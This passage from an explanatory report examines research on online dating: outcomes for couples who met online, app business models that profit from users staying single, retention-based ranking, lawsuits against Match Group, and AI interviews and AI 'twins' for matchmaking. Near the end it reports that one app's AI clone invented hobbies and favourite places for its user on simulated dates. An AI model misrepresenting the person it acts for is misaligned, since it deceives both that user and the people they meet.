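Among couples who had met since 1995, the adjusted ratio was 0.96, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.66 to 1.39. This rules out a large difference in break-ups but not a moderate one. The study had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the true odds were at least 1.5 times as high. By 2015 only 46% of eligible participants were responding, but weighting the data to account for this barely changed the results.

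Heterosexual couples who had met through dating sites also married sooner. Half of those who stayed together had married within three to four years, while couples who had met offline took more than ten years to reach the same share. This part of the follow-up included only 13 marriages between people who had met through dating sites, but a larger set of marriages from 1998 to 2014 showed the same pattern. Rosenfeld accepts that people ready to marry may have been more likely to join dating sites. All the couples had met by early 2009, before swiping apps.

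In more recent studies, people who met their partners offline tend to report better relationships. Liesel Sharabi found that people who had met their spouses through online dating reported less satisfying and less stable marriages, though their ratings were still above the midpoint of the scale, according to PsyPost (2023). In the 50-country survey by Kowal and colleagues, people who had met online scored 0.06 to 0.08 points lower (out of 5) on intimacy, passion and commitment, and 0.08 lower on satisfaction.

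Kowal and colleagues report the satisfaction gap as an effect size of 0.43 standard deviations, which is hard to reconcile with a gap of 0.08 points on a five-point scale, because answers would need a standard deviation of only 0.19. If the standard deviation was closer to 0.9, the effect was about 0.09, and a randomly chosen person who had met their partner offline would be more satisfied than one who had met online about 53% of the time. The researchers adjusted for age, gender, social status and length of relationship. They could not adjust for personality or what people had been looking for, and they surveyed only couples who were still together.

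The gaps in the American and 50-country surveys were in opposite directions, and each was less than 3% of the satisfaction scale's range. Online dating may have become worse as apps replaced websites, or different people may now use it. Neither gap is large enough to help a company much in designing an algorithm.

Marriage records can also show who marries whom. *Effect of Online Dating on Assortative Mating* (Lee, 2016) used verified information about South Korean spouses to compare couples who met through online dating with couples who met in other ways. The online couples were less alike in occupation and less likely to come from the same area, but more alike in education. Lee's 2008 simulation had predicted the differences in occupation and area. It had also predicted that a wider choice of partners would make couples less alike in education, reducing the share with the same level from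 79% to 62%. That prediction may have failed because the simulation let everyone meet all the single people in the population, whereas real online daters are a self-selected group.

### Which outcome to count

Even a company that could follow every user for ten years would have to decide what to count as a success. *Explaining the prevalence of marital conflict* lists five measures that researchers use to judge how marriages are going: happiness, satisfaction, divorce, infidelity and violence between partners. A marriage can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

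Divorce is the easiest outcome to count but among the hardest to interpret. Ershov, Fong and Yildirim (2026), in *What Happens When Dating Goes Online?*, estimated how online dating affected marriage and divorce in US counties. Simply comparing counties would mislead, because a county with many single people will have both heavy app use and few marriages. The economists therefore predicted each county's app use from use in counties 20 to 100 km away, assuming that more users nearby make an app more attractive but don't otherwise affect local marriages. They acknowledge that this is a strong assumption.

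Ershov and colleagues found that from 2002 to 2013, when people used dating websites on computers, a 1% increase in use raised divorces by 0.50% and had no clear effect on marriages. From 2017 to 2023, a 1% increase in app use reduced divorces by 0.33% and marriages by 0.40%. The divorce figures alone don't show whether websites did harm or apps did good. Websites may have helped some people leave bad marriages for better relationships, and divorces may have fallen with app use partly because fewer people were marrying. The researchers draw no conclusion about whether people ended up better off.

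Duration has a similar flaw, as three invented couples show. Each person rates the relationship from 0 to 10.

| | Years together | Her rating | His rating | Average rating × years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth and Imran | 10 | 8 | 8 | 80 |
| Aisha and Mateusz | 10 | 2 | 9 | 55 |
| Jo and Callum | 2 | 8 | 8 | 16 |

Mateusz controls Aisha's money and she is afraid of him. Jo and Callum were happy for two years and parted on good terms when he moved abroad. If a system measures success by years together, Aisha's relationship scores the same as Ruth's and five times as high as Jo's. If it multiplies the average rating by the number of years, Aisha's relationship still scores more than three times as high as Jo's. Using the lower of the two ratings would identify Aisha's relationship as bad, but multiplying that rating by years would still put it ahead of Jo's, by 20 to 16.

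The calculation also ignores the eight years after Jo and Callum separated, when Jo may have met someone else or been content on her own. A company could capture these outcomes by following people instead of relationships. One, three and five years after a group of users joined in a given month, it would ask all of them how satisfied they were with their romantic lives, whether or not they had found a partner. This would also include users who never got a match, whom a survey of couples leaves out.

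The studies of existing couples found that a person's satisfaction depends heavily on their own temperament. A single user's answer is therefore a poor measure of how well the app works, but random assignment would balance temperaments across large groups. Following everyone would be expensive, and many people would object to a dating company contacting them five years into a marriage. A shorter follow-up would cost less but could survey couples while they are still newly in love.

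A company needs to measure abuse separately, because average satisfaction can be high even when a small number of people come to serious harm. It could set a limit on reported violence or coercion that applies no matter how much satisfaction improves. It would have to question partners apart from each other and let them choose a safe way to reply, since an abusive partner may read their messages. Even then, the people in most danger may be the least able to answer.

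## How platforms earn money and what they optimise

Most dating apps are free to join and make their money from users who pay for extra features. *Swipe Right to Pay* (2026), a report by the US advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative, puts subscriptions and in-app purchases at more than 98% of revenue at Match Group, which owns Tinder, Hinge, OkCupid and Match.com. Americans who pay for online dating spend about $19 a month on average. An app loses two customers when a couple who met on it leave, but it also loses customers who give up on finding a partner.

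### What a happy couple costs

Suppose a subscriber pays a monthly fee F, and each month has a chance s of leaving with a partner and a chance g of giving up. Then:

expected revenue per subscriber = F / (s + g)

With an invented fee of $20, four algorithms might compare like this:

| | Leave with a partner each month | Give up each month | Expected revenue | Eventually leave with a partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
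| Original | 2% | 8% | $200 | 20% |
| More couples | 4% | 8% | $167 | 33% |
| More couples, fewer give up | 4% | 6% | $200 | 40% |
| More couples, far fewer give up | 4% | 4% | $250 | 50% |

The second algorithm doubles the rate at which people find partners and costs the company $33 per subscriber. The fourth also doubles that rate but earns more than the original, because people who go on promising dates take longer to lose hope. So a company can profit from better matching if it keeps enough users from giving up.

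New users can also replace the ones who leave. On the original figures, Ruth and Imran would have paid another $400 between them. The company would recover that amount if their wedding persuaded two friends to subscribe.

### A matchmaker that profits from imperfect matching

*Search, Matching, and Online Platforms* (Antler, Bird and Fershtman, 2024) models a dating platform with no competitors. Each person's tastes are a point on a circle, and the closer two people are, the better they suit each other. The platform can tell whether two people are within a certain distance, and introduces only those who are. The couple then leave the platform and gradually learn how well suited they are. Either partner can end the relationship and return to the platform for a fee, while newcomers join free.

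If a share γ of introductions leads to a lasting relationship, a user has 1/γ − 1 failed relationships on average before one that lasts, and pays the fee φ after each failure:

expected payments = (1/γ − 1) × φ

The platform could improve its service by introducing people faster or by judging their fit more accurately. The numbers below are invented, but they change in the directions that the model predicts if the fee stays the same:

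| | Introduces people within | Couples stay together within | Introductions that last | Average paid returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90° | 30° | 33% | 2.0 |
| Faster search | 90° | 25° | 28% | 2.6 |
| Better information | 45° | 21° | 47% | 1.1 |

Faster search makes people choosier because they can replace a mediocre partner sooner, so they return to the platform more often and pay more. Better information about fit also makes them choosier, but it improves introductions by more than it raises their standards, so fewer return. Both changes help users, but only faster search raises the platform's profit. The platform therefore has no incentive to collect better information, or even to use all the information it has.

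The model leaves out pressures that might push a real company to make better matches. It assumes that the same number of newcomers arrive however well the platform works, and that nobody gives up on finding a partner. Antler and colleagues note that real apps still show users a vast number of unlikely partners despite having far more data than they once did, as the model would predict. But the speed-dating studies suggest another explanation, that nobody knows how to predict which strangers will suit each other, in which case even a well-intentioned company would show Ruth many men who were wrong for her.

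Gieselmann (2025), in *(Mis-)Matchmaker*, shows how more data could leave users worse off. In her model, everyone agrees on who is most desirable, and the platform chooses whom each user meets. If it can't charge desirable users a higher fee, it may repeatedly introduce them to less desirable people, whom they reject. Both groups then search for longer and pay more. The platform can do this only if it can tell the two groups apart.

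Gieselmann also considers why a company might not charge each user a large personal fee and introduce the right partner at once. People may dislike paying upfront but tolerate advertisements. They may also overestimate their desirability, so they expect a short search and then pay for more months than they planned.

### Competition and reputation

*Matchmaker competition and technology provision* (Wu, Zhang and Padmanabhan, 2018) examines when a matchmaker would choose to offer a less effective service. A company without competitors can charge a high fee, so it loses more revenue each time a customer finds a partner and leaves. Competition lowers fees and gives companies a reason to improve their matching, because better matching attracts customers from rivals.

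Some market forces discourage dating apps from making lasting matches. People prefer an app with many users, so a couple who leave make it less attractive to those who remain. Patient users may choose a cheap, ineffective app until they feel ready to settle down, which gives competing companies less reason to improve.

*Price of Anarchy in Algorithmic Matching of Romantic Partners*, a 2024 paper, reports that introducing competition between matching sites aligned the sites' interests with those of their users in experiments with human subjects. In game theory, the price of anarchy is the welfare lost when people or companies pursue their own interests. The paper proves that, in its model, this loss has a limit that doesn't rise with the number of users.

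There are many dating apps, but common ownership weakens competition between them. Groundwork Collaborative puts Tinder's 2025 market share at 25%, Bumble's at 24% and Hinge's at 18%. Match Group owns both Tinder and Hinge, so a frustrated Tinder user who switches to Hinge is still its customer.

Users do leave, however. Tinder's monthly users in the United States fell from 18 million in early 2022 to 11 million in late 2025, according to the same report. Anh Luong of Warwick Business School writes that four of the biggest apps in Britain together lost more than a million users in one year, and links this to boredom, rude behaviour and growing suspicion of the algorithms. A bad reputation can evidently lose an app money. But good matching improves an app's reputation only if users can recognise it, and someone who has had five dull dates can't tell whether to blame the algorithm, the local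 supply of single people or bad luck.

### Ranking people to keep users active

Some researchers want recommenders to optimise directly for retention. In *Beyond Match Maximization and Fairness*, Kishimoto, Takehi and colleagues (2026) argue that retention is the ultimate goal of most matching platforms, since many depend on subscriptions. They checked whether people who logged in to a large Japanese dating platform in February 2025 logged in again in March. Those with few matches in February were much less likely to return, and the first few matches made the most difference.

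Their method, MRet, estimates a retention curve for each user from the user's profile and history. The curve gives the chance that the user will stay, depending on how many matches they have had. It typically rises steeply at first and then flattens. When someone opens the app, MRet looks for the candidates who would most increase the two people's chances of staying:

gain = [f(x, m + r) − f(x, m)] + [f(y, n + r) − f(y, n)]

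Here f is the retention curve, r is the chance that viewer x and candidate y will match, and m and n are the numbers of matches x and y have had.

Suppose that another match would raise Ruth's chance of staying by ten percentage points. Mateusz already has plenty of matches, Imran has one and Callum has none. If a 10% chance of a match brings a tenth of the benefit of a certain one, the gains in percentage points are:

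| | Chance of a match with Ruth | Ruth's gain | His gain from a certain match | His expected gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mateusz | 30% | 3.0 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Imran | 10% | 1.0 | 25 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Callum | 2% | 0.2 | 40 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

An app that maximised matches would put Mateusz first. MRet puts Imran first because a match would do much more to keep him on the app than it would to keep Mateusz. Callum needs a match most, but his chance of getting one with Ruth is too low for MRet to put him first.

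Choosing a whole list is harder, because one promising profile reduces how much Ruth gains from the next. Checking every possible list would take far too long on a real app. Kishimoto and colleagues assume that each extra match adds less than the one before. MRet can then score each candidate separately and sort by score, which maximises a guaranteed minimum for the list's total gain. In a simulation with 20 people on each side, where every list could be checked, this method did almost exactly as well as the best possible lists.

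In a larger simulation, with 1,000 artificial users on each side, the researchers compared MRet with ranking people by their chance of a match, showing them at random, and a fairness method that gave people exposure in proportion to their average chance of a match. MRet retained the most users, though it produced only about 70% as many matches as ranking by chance of a match, which produced the most. That ranking produced far more matches than random lists but retained almost the same share of users. The fairness method did worse than MRet because it did not account for how many matches each person needed in order to stay.

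The researchers then used data on 1,000 men and 1,000 women from the Japanese platform, filling in the missing match probabilities with a statistical model. They built the retention curves from 60,000 separate records. Matches were much rarer in this simulation, and random lists and the fairness method retained significantly fewer users. MRet again retained the most users, and maximising matches came second.

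However, no real users received MRet's recommendations. The simulated users stayed or left according to the curves that MRet was trying to learn, so the simulation could not test whether matches cause people to stay. Keen users probably swipe more, get more matches as a result, and would have logged in the next month anyway.

The data also don't separate users who left in a relationship from users who gave up. Kishimoto and colleagues count anyone who logged in during March as retained and everyone else as lost. Suppose 1,000 people use an app in February. With one ranking, 100 leave with a partner and 200 give up. With another, 20 leave with a partner and 230 give up. The second ranking retains more users, 75% against 70%, although only a fifth as many leave with a partner.

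The confusion does little harm to users with no matches. They haven't found a partner on the app, so giving them a better chance of a match probably helps both them and the company. But if people with many good matches tend to leave because one of those matches became a relationship, their curves will bend downwards, and MRet will learn to give them fewer matches. A company could instead count users who leave with a partner as successes, but it would need to identify them, and many people don't answer exit surveys.

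### A live test on a job site

Ute, Ichimura and Saito (2026), in *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable*, tested a simpler version of this idea on Wantedly Visit, a Japanese job-matching service. Recruiters there look through recommended candidates and send messages, called scouts, to the ones they like. The site had ranked candidates by the chance that a recruiter would send a scout and the candidate would reply.

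For four weeks from 10 November 2025, about 3,000 randomly chosen recruiters saw a new ranking and another 3,000 saw the old one. The new ranking raised the scores of candidates who had recently received fewer than three scouts, provided they had a reasonable chance of a match. The increase was smaller for candidates who already appeared near the top of many lists.

Each group of recruiters saw roughly 20,000 candidates. The odds of a candidate becoming inactive were 4.3% lower with the new ranking, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.128). The result is compatible with a reduction of up to about 10% or an increase of up to about 1%. Matches were 5.4% higher, which could also have been chance. Ute and colleagues found no sign that more companies left.

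Many candidates appeared to recruiters from both groups, which would have hidden part of any effect. Among candidates seen by only one group, the odds of becoming inactive were 5.2% lower, but the difference was still not significant. The experiment therefore only weakly supports the idea that spreading attention keeps people on a platform. It also has the same flaw as the dating data, since a candidate who stopped logging in after finding a job counted as a loss.

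### What each way of paying rewards

A company could reduce the conflict by charging for something other than time on the app.

| What the customer pays for | What it rewards | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Each month of access | Keeping users active | The company shows the best candidates late |
| Roses and extra visibility | Making users want an advantage | The company makes the free service worse |
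| A whole search, paid upfront | Signing up clients | The company stops trying after it has the money |
| Each date | Arranging first dates | The company arranges many unpromising ones |
| An engagement or marriage | Getting couples to commit | The matchmaker rushes couples, or couples hide their engagement |
| Nothing, or a subsidised fee | Whatever the government counts | Officials credit the service with marriages that would have happened anyway |

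*Pricing Strategies for Online Dating Platforms* (Cui and Hamilton, 2022) compares subscriptions with a one-time fee for a whole search. Suppose an app shows Ruth one group of men in the first month and another in the second if she is still searching. She has a 90% chance of finding a partner in one group and a 10% chance in the other, so her overall chance is 91% in either order. With a monthly subscription, she pays for an average of 1.1 months if the better group comes first and 1.9 months if it comes second, so the company earns 73% more by showing her the worse group first. With a one-time fee, the company earns the same either way and saves itself work by starting with the better group.

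The example assumes that Ruth stays after a hopeless first month. A real user might cancel, which limits how long a company can profitably make people wait.

In Cui and Hamilton's model, a one-time fee is at least as profitable as a subscription when serving another user costs the company almost nothing. If users tend to lose patience faster than they find partners, more of them also find partners under the one-time fee. Companies still use subscriptions partly because they are easier to enforce. A company paid upfront may neglect its client, while one paid only once the client finds a partner may never learn of the match.

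The matchmaking company Selective Search avoids part of this problem by selling a set number of introductions over a set period. Clients can check whether they received the promised introductions, but the company has fulfilled its contract even if all of them go badly.

Breeze and Known charge for dates, which ties payment more closely to what users want. But neither company earns more if a date leads to a relationship, and both can earn again if it doesn't. Refunding bad dates would give them a reason to be selective about the dates they arrange, but it would also tempt users to claim refunds for dates they had enjoyed.

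Some marriage agencies in Japan charge a fee when a client gets engaged, similar to the marriage bonus that Korea's individual matchmakers charged. This removes the reason to keep a promising couple apart. But the matchmaker gets the same fee for a doubtful couple as for a happy one, and can collect it sooner by persuading a hesitant client to accept. A designer could hold back part of the fee until the first anniversary, but by then the couple may not want to hear from their matchmaker.

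A government can run a matchmaking service without needing to profit from single people. But a count of marriages, such as the 285 reported for Tokyo's app, could mislead officials, because they could raise it by admitting mainly applicants who were likely to marry soon anyway. They would learn more by offering places at random when too many people apply, then comparing marriage rates and satisfaction between applicants who were offered a place and those who were not.

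Apps that sell extra features have a further conflict. If Imran buys a boost that moves his profile up women's lists, other men move down and have more reason to buy one too. If they all do, their relative positions don't change, but the company earns money from each of them. In 2024, Hinge users could pay $3.99 to send a rose to a "standout" profile, according to Michigan Public (2024). In the South Korean experiment, virtual roses did not sway the most desirable people. Hinge's customers may therefore be paying to send roses where they help least, although a rose on Hinge also lets them contact people they otherwise couldn't.

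### The Match Group lawsuit

On Valentine's Day 2024, six dating app users sued Match Group in a federal court in California, seeking to represent other subscribers nationwide. They alleged that Tinder, Hinge and the company's other apps used addictive, game-like features to "lock users into a perpetual pay-to-play loop" (Ortutay, 2024, *Dateless?*). They said this contradicted Hinge's slogan, "designed to be deleted".

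Match Group called the lawsuit "ridiculous". It told Insurance Journal (2024) that its business model was "not based on advertising or engagement metrics" and that the company worked to get people on dates and off its apps. However, a company that earns almost nothing from advertising can still earn more when its subscribers stay single.

The court never decided who was right. Match Group argued that users had agreed to arbitration, a private process for settling disputes outside court, when they accepted its terms of service. A judge ruled in its favour on 5 December 2024 (Whitford, *Match Group addictive design lawsuit should be arbitrated, US judge says*, 2024). The users had to bring their claims individually (Clarkson Law Firm, *Dating app class-action must go to arbitration*, 2024), and the court put the case on hold. MLex reported in December 2025 that the case had ended (*Match Group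 addictive design litigation terminated in US following arbitration ruling*).

Match Group paid $14 million in August 2025 to settle a separate case brought by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. *Owner of Match.com, OkCupid, Other Dating Sites Will Pay $14M* (2025) describes allegations that the company tricked people into subscribing, locked them out of their accounts and made it hard to cancel. According to Groundwork Collaborative, the agency also alleged that more than half of the messages and likes that free users received between 2013 and 2016 came from accounts Match had already flagged as fraudulent. These allegations are about how the company sold subscriptions and don't address whether it hid suitable partners.

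### Whether apps hold back good matches

None of these lawsuits, models or experiments shows that a dating app has secretly withheld good matches to keep people paying. Groundwork Collaborative says that "mounting evidence" points to apps designed to prevent meaningful matches, but it bases this on the companies' incentives, the lawsuit's untested allegations and users' suspicions. Wu and Padmanabhan's model shows why a matchmaker might underperform, but they say in INSEAD Knowledge's *Do Dating Apps Really Want You to Find Love?* that they are not accusing companies of doing so deliberately.

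A senior executive in another industry, recruiting, complained to researchers that the firm's technology was satisfying clients faster than its sales team could replace them, so the firm experimented with a less effective version. This anecdote is anonymous, but it suggests that the temptation to offer a less effective product is real.

Some apps openly restrict access to promising people. Hinge puts profiles it expects a user to like in a separate feed. Users can contact these people only by sending a rose, and they get one free rose a week. A proposed class action described in Law360's *Match.com Omits That Best Matches Cost Extra, Suit Says* alleges that Match.com advertises its "most compatible" matches without first disclosing that they cost extra. OkCupid's experiment with false scores also steered some well-matched pairs away from each other, though its purpose wasn't to sell subscriptions.

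An app could also start holding back good matches without anyone intending it. If a company tries many rankings and keeps whichever brings in the most revenue, it may select one that delays relationships, and its engineers would see only that subscribers were staying longer. An auditor with access to the company's records could check whether the app routinely showed users promising matches later than its own predictions justified. The auditor could also search past experiments for rankings that the company rejected because they earned less, even though they produced more couples.

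## AI interviews and simulated dates

Matchmaking companies can use language models in two new ways to judge whether strangers will suit each other. In an AI interview, a model questions each user and then compares different users' answers. In a simulated date, the system scores a conversation between two users' AI twins. An AI twin is a language model given information about a person so that it talks or judges as that person would.

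### From an interview to an introduction

A questionnaire has the same questions for everyone, but an AI interviewer can ask follow-up questions. If Ruth says she wants a churchgoer, it can ask why. She might explain that choir practice fills her week and that she mainly wants a man who won't resent it. Imran never goes to church but spends three evenings a week with a running club, so he might suit her well, although her first answer seemed to rule him out.

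After the interviews, a model can summarize each transcript, then read two summaries together and rate how well the people fit. Rating every possible pair would be slow, so a system can first convert each summary into a list of numbers, as Breeze does with profiles, and use the numbers to choose the most promising pairs for the model to read.

AI interviews may not predict attraction any better than questionnaires do. Joel and colleagues could not predict from long questionnaires which speed daters would especially like each other, and interviews collect much of the same information. An interview could do better if the useful information is in how people talk, or in details that questionnaires leave out. A company could test this by interviewing people before a speed-dating event and checking whether its model predicts which dates each person will like best.

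### Sending the twins to meet first

*Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated conversations with real ones. The real ones came from CANDOR, a collection of 1,656 video calls in which strangers talked for at least 25 minutes and then rated how much they liked each other from 1 to 7. Many participants made several calls, so the researchers could build a person's AI twin from some calls and test it on another.

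1. They set aside 355 calls for testing. Nobody took part in more than one of these, so the calls involved 710 people.
2. They wrote a persona card for each person, with their age, sex, education, self-rated personality and three excerpts of about 400 words from their other calls.
3. They gave each card to a language model and told it to talk the way the person talks in the excerpts.
4. Each pair of twins held four conversations. The researchers repeated this with four versions of the twins, which made 5,680 conversations in all.
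5. After each conversation, the model used each person's card to rate how much that person would like the other. The researchers averaged these ratings for the pair and compared them with the average of the two people's real ratings.

The researchers used rank correlations, which measure how well the predictions put the 355 pairs in order.

| Information used | Correlation with real liking |
|---|---|
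| The two persona cards, with no conversation | 0.181 |
| Twins' conversations, first round | 0.231 |
| Questionnaires | 0.242 |
| Twins' conversations, second round | 0.277 |
| Transcript of the real call | 0.321 |
| Questionnaires and past ratings | 0.330 |

The first row is the closest to an AI interview, because the model reads about two people and predicts how well they will get on. Letting the twins talk gave a somewhat better prediction, even in the first round.

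The figure of 0.277 needs some caution. In the first round, which the researchers had planned in detail beforehand, conversations stopped after 40 turns, and the twins did slightly worse than the questionnaires. The researchers got 0.277 in a second round, after allowing longer conversations and making other changes. They had already seen the real ratings by then, and they describe this round as exploratory. The twins' lead over the questionnaires is also small for a sample of 355 pairs.

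The model did nearly as well with the twins' conversations as with transcripts of the real calls (difference 0.044, 95% confidence interval −0.051 to 0.142). But transcripts leave out faces and tone of voice, so this doesn't mean a simulated conversation is nearly as informative as meeting someone.

When the researchers gave the model a simulated conversation between a different pair, the correlation fell to −0.038, so the information must have come from the conversation and not just from the cards. The twins' conversations also contained some information that the questionnaires and past ratings lacked, since a correlation of 0.156 remained after the researchers accounted for these. However, adding the twins' ratings to the questionnaires and past ratings improved predictions only from 0.315 to about 0.34 on pairs left out of the fitting, and this improvement could have been chance.

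Simulated conversations may work less well in other settings. In a pilot with 1,030 pairs of negotiators, the model's predictions of how much they liked each other had a correlation of 0.523 with the actual values when based on the real negotiations, but only 0.159 when based on simulated negotiations between their twins.

### Likeable people and well-suited pairs

A pair's average rating can be high because both people are likeable or easy to please, without any pair-specific attraction. A correlation across pairs mixes these together. Suppose a system knows only how likeable four people are in general:

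| Pair | Predicted average rating | Real average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Aisha and Mateusz | 7 | 7 |
| Aisha and Imran | 5 | 4 |
| Ruth and Mateusz | 5 | 4 |
| Ruth and Imran | 3 | 5 |

The predictions have a rank correlation of 0.33 with the real ratings, which is higher than the twins' correlation. But the system would introduce Ruth to Mateusz, although she would get on better with Imran.

Each person appeared in only one test call, so Ye and colleagues could not check whether twins can choose between two possible partners for the same person, which is a matchmaker's main task. The remaining correlation of 0.156 may include some pair-specific liking, but it may also reflect general likeability, which the researchers could measure only roughly from one to three past calls per person. If a correlation of 0.156 held among Ruth's own candidates, picking the top-scoring one of 20 would bring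 a gain of about 0.29 standard deviations, compared with 0.52 for a correlation of 0.277.

The calls were also conversations between strangers, not dates. Participants gave each other an average rating of 6.0 out of 7, which leaves little room to distinguish a pleasant chat from a remarkable one. Nobody recorded whether they wanted to meet again.

The researchers used a fairly small language model, with 27 billion parameters, and ran it on their own computers because CANDOR's rules exclude outside services. A stronger model might produce more realistic conversations and extract more information from them, so the study doesn't show the limit of what twins can do.

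### Talking like someone and judging like them

Ye and colleagues also tested whether twins predict better when they sound more like the people they represent. In the second round, the correlation fell from 0.277 for ordinary twins to 0.129 when they trained the model further on participants' speech, to 0.004 when they adjusted its internal activity separately for each person, and to 0.094 when they did both.

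The altered twins often talked badly. Those with the extra training repeated whole sentences in about 70% of conversations, compared with 6% for ordinary twins and none for real people. In this experiment, the two methods did more harm than good, but a twin that imitated someone well might still be useful.

The twins' ratings were poor predictors of which person in a pair liked the other more. In the 223 pairs where one person gave a higher rating than the other, they identified that person only 53–54% of the time, which was not reliably better than chance. The people's past ratings did slightly better, at 56%.

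Twins also gave ratings that were too low, averaging 4.3 to 4.5 where people averaged 6.0. Telling each twin its owner's past average rating raised the twins' average to 5.7, but the model relied too heavily on that number. Replacing it with another person's past average cut the correlation between the twins' ratings and their owners' from 0.284 to 0.005.

A better approach was to learn from real ratings how much weight to give the twins' answers. The researchers asked each twin seven questions after a conversation, such as whether it had felt liked and whether it would talk to the other person again. They combined these answers with the owner's questionnaire and past ratings in a simple formula fitted to 574 other real calls.

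On the twins' conversations, the formula reached a correlation of 0.378. In another test, on pairs left out of the fitting, it improved on questionnaires and past ratings by 0.059, with a confidence interval from 0.001 to 0.115. The improvement was 0.022 without the twins' answers, so the twins seem to add a little. The formula correctly identified who liked the other more about 61% of the time, with or without the twins' answers.

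### Simulations of dates and couples

Other researchers have tested simulations on actual daters. *Love First, Know Later* (Shang, Yan and Liu, 2025) uses data from Columbia University's 2002 to 2004 speed-dating events and also attempts to distinguish married couples from divorced ones. *CogniPair* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the team behind the twin study, uses twins of 551 of the Columbia speed daters. *RELATE-Sim* (Yue, Xu and colleagues, 2025) simulates couples who were already together.

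| | Outcome predicted | Comparison method | Score of comparison | Score of simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Love First, Know Later* | Both say yes after a speed date | Logistic regression | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| *Love First, Know Later* | Married or already divorced | Logistic regression | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| *CogniPair* | Both say yes after a speed date | Debate between language models | 69.1% | 77.8% |
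| *RELATE-Sim* | Still together two years later | Language model reading personas | 48.5% | 64.4% |

The scores for *Love First, Know Later* are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and fall when a method misses real cases or raises false alarms. The percentages are shares of correct predictions.

On speed dates, the simulation predicted matches no better than logistic regression. It had a tiny advantage in F1, but it ranked a pair who matched above a pair who did not 60% of the time, compared with 61% for logistic regression. The divorce test used 170 couples' answers to 54 questions about matters such as trust and arguments. Logistic regression separated divorced couples from the others almost perfectly, so the answers evidently contained most of what a predictor needed. The test also classified couples by their current status rather than forecasting whether they would divorce.

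Shang and colleagues also prove that as simulated people behave more like the real ones, the resulting pairings approach the best stable matching. The theorem assumes that a few critical moments decide how a relationship turns out, and that people respond to them predictably. The proof also relies on there being only one stable matching, which is true if both members of every pair value each other equally, but not in general, as the earlier example with A, B, X and Y showed.

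*CogniPair* reports a larger gain, but only over other language-model methods. As with predictions of divorce, high accuracy may mean little if most dates don't lead to a match. With only the preferences people stated at the start, *CogniPair* was right 58.9% of the time, and its higher figure depended on updating those preferences at later points. In a separate check, 20 people watched their own twins on simulated dates and agreed with 74% of the twins' choices. This suggests that the twins were recognisable, but none of the 20 people went on the dates.

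*RELATE-Sim* is the only one of the three that predicts a later outcome. A language model acting as game master puts a simulated couple through turning points, such as a serious argument or a move to another city. The simulated partners choose between three or four responses at each one, and the game master estimates how committed the couple are. Yue and colleagues ran five simulations for each of 101 couples and used the most common prediction.

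The comparison method did slightly worse than a coin toss, so beating it proves little. For example, if two-thirds of the couples stayed together, simply predicting that outcome for every couple would have beaten the simulation. In another test, on 71 couples, simulated commitment averaged 2.78 on a five-point scale for couples who had married and 2.61 for the rest, a very small difference.

A matchmaker couldn't use the method on strangers, because Yue and colleagues built the personas partly from what partners had said about each other and their conflicts. They say that *RELATE-Sim* is not a matchmaking algorithm. None of these studies, including the one with video calls, predicted whether two people who had never met would form a lasting relationship.

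### What AI matchmakers offer

Known has gone further than most companies in replacing swipes with interviews. Its AI calls new users for about 30 minutes and asks about their work, hobbies, past relationships, religious views and ideal partner (Song, *AI Dating App*, 2026). It also analyses their hesitations, intonation and laughter. The app then proposes one person at a time (SFist, *New AI Dating App Out of SF*, 2026). If both people agree to pay $15, the app chooses the time, books a restaurant and opens messaging on the morning of the date.

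In an early test in San Francisco, 80% of Known's introductions led to dates, according to company figures reported in TechCrunch's *Known uses voice AI to help you go on more in-person dates*. The company also claims that users accepted 50% of proposed dates, compared with one in 30 elsewhere, according to DatingNews.

Neither figure shows that the AI is good at judging compatibility. As with Date Drop, scarcity may explain much of the difference, and the half hour that Known's users spend in an interview may also contribute. Known could find out how much its matching contributes by pairing some users with a randomly chosen person who meets their basic requirements, keeping the interview and fee the same, and asking everyone afterwards how the date went.

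Most public information about Known's dates comes from individual users. Erica Solberg, a 32-year-old in San Diego, told reporters that on Hinge she might have rejected her first match from Known. They turned out to have a lot in common but didn't meet again. She talked to her second match for four hours and went on another date with him.

Other companies use AI in different ways:

- Joey, another AI matchmaker, asks how important politics is in a user's relationships, what time they woke up and how often they have talked to their family that week, as Axios' *AI wants to be your wingman* (2026) describes. It then introduces people by text.
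- Tinder's Chemistry asks for access to the photos on a user's phone to improve its matching, according to Green (2026), in *Navigating Privacy Risks and Ethical Dilemmas in Dating Apps*.
- Facebook Dating added an assistant with customisable search in September 2025. Experts called it "too little, too late", as Paoli (2025) reported in *Meta's Facebook introduced a dating AI bot to alleviate 'swipe fatigue'*.
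- Bumble's Bee asks users about their goals, lifestyle and way of communicating, then explains why it has matched them with someone, according to SwipeStats' *AI Dating Apps in 2026*, a blog post by a company that sells dating-app analysis. Bumble's plans may change again, since SEXTECHGUIDE's *Dating Appdates (Nov 2026)* (2026) reports that the company is going private in a $1.3 billion sale.
- Overtone, from Hinge's founder Justin McLeod, promises introductions based on voice and relationship science, without profiles or "algorithmic feeds trained on split-second impulses". In August 2026 it had raised $18 million and planned to launch in a few places by the end of the year, but had disclosed little about how it would choose people, SEXTECHGUIDE found.

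Explanations like Bee's, or Known's written summaries, may help users decide whom to meet. They may also influence users by suggestion, as OkCupid's false scores did. A language model can write a plausible case for almost any two people, so a persuasive explanation is not evidence of a good match. A company could test its explanations by showing users ones written for random pairs and seeing whether users find those just as convincing.

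Some services also use twins. On the dating app Volar, users' clones went on simulated first dates and could message hundreds of profiles a week. *Are AI Clones the Future of Dating?* reports that its writer's clone made up hobbies and favourite coffee shops for him. Someone who liked the clone for those hobbies would have been disappointed on meeting him. The app Winged builds a persona from a user's voice, and its *Privacy Policy* says that this agent can talk to other users' agents and help schedule dates.

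### What the interviewer learns

An AI interview can record a user explaining why their last relationship ended, what they believe about God and whether they want children, whereas a swipe shows only that they liked a photograph. A system that analyses the user's pauses may also draw conclusions about subjects they chose not to discuss. Those conclusions may be wrong, since the user might pause because of a noise outside rather than because they are hiding something.

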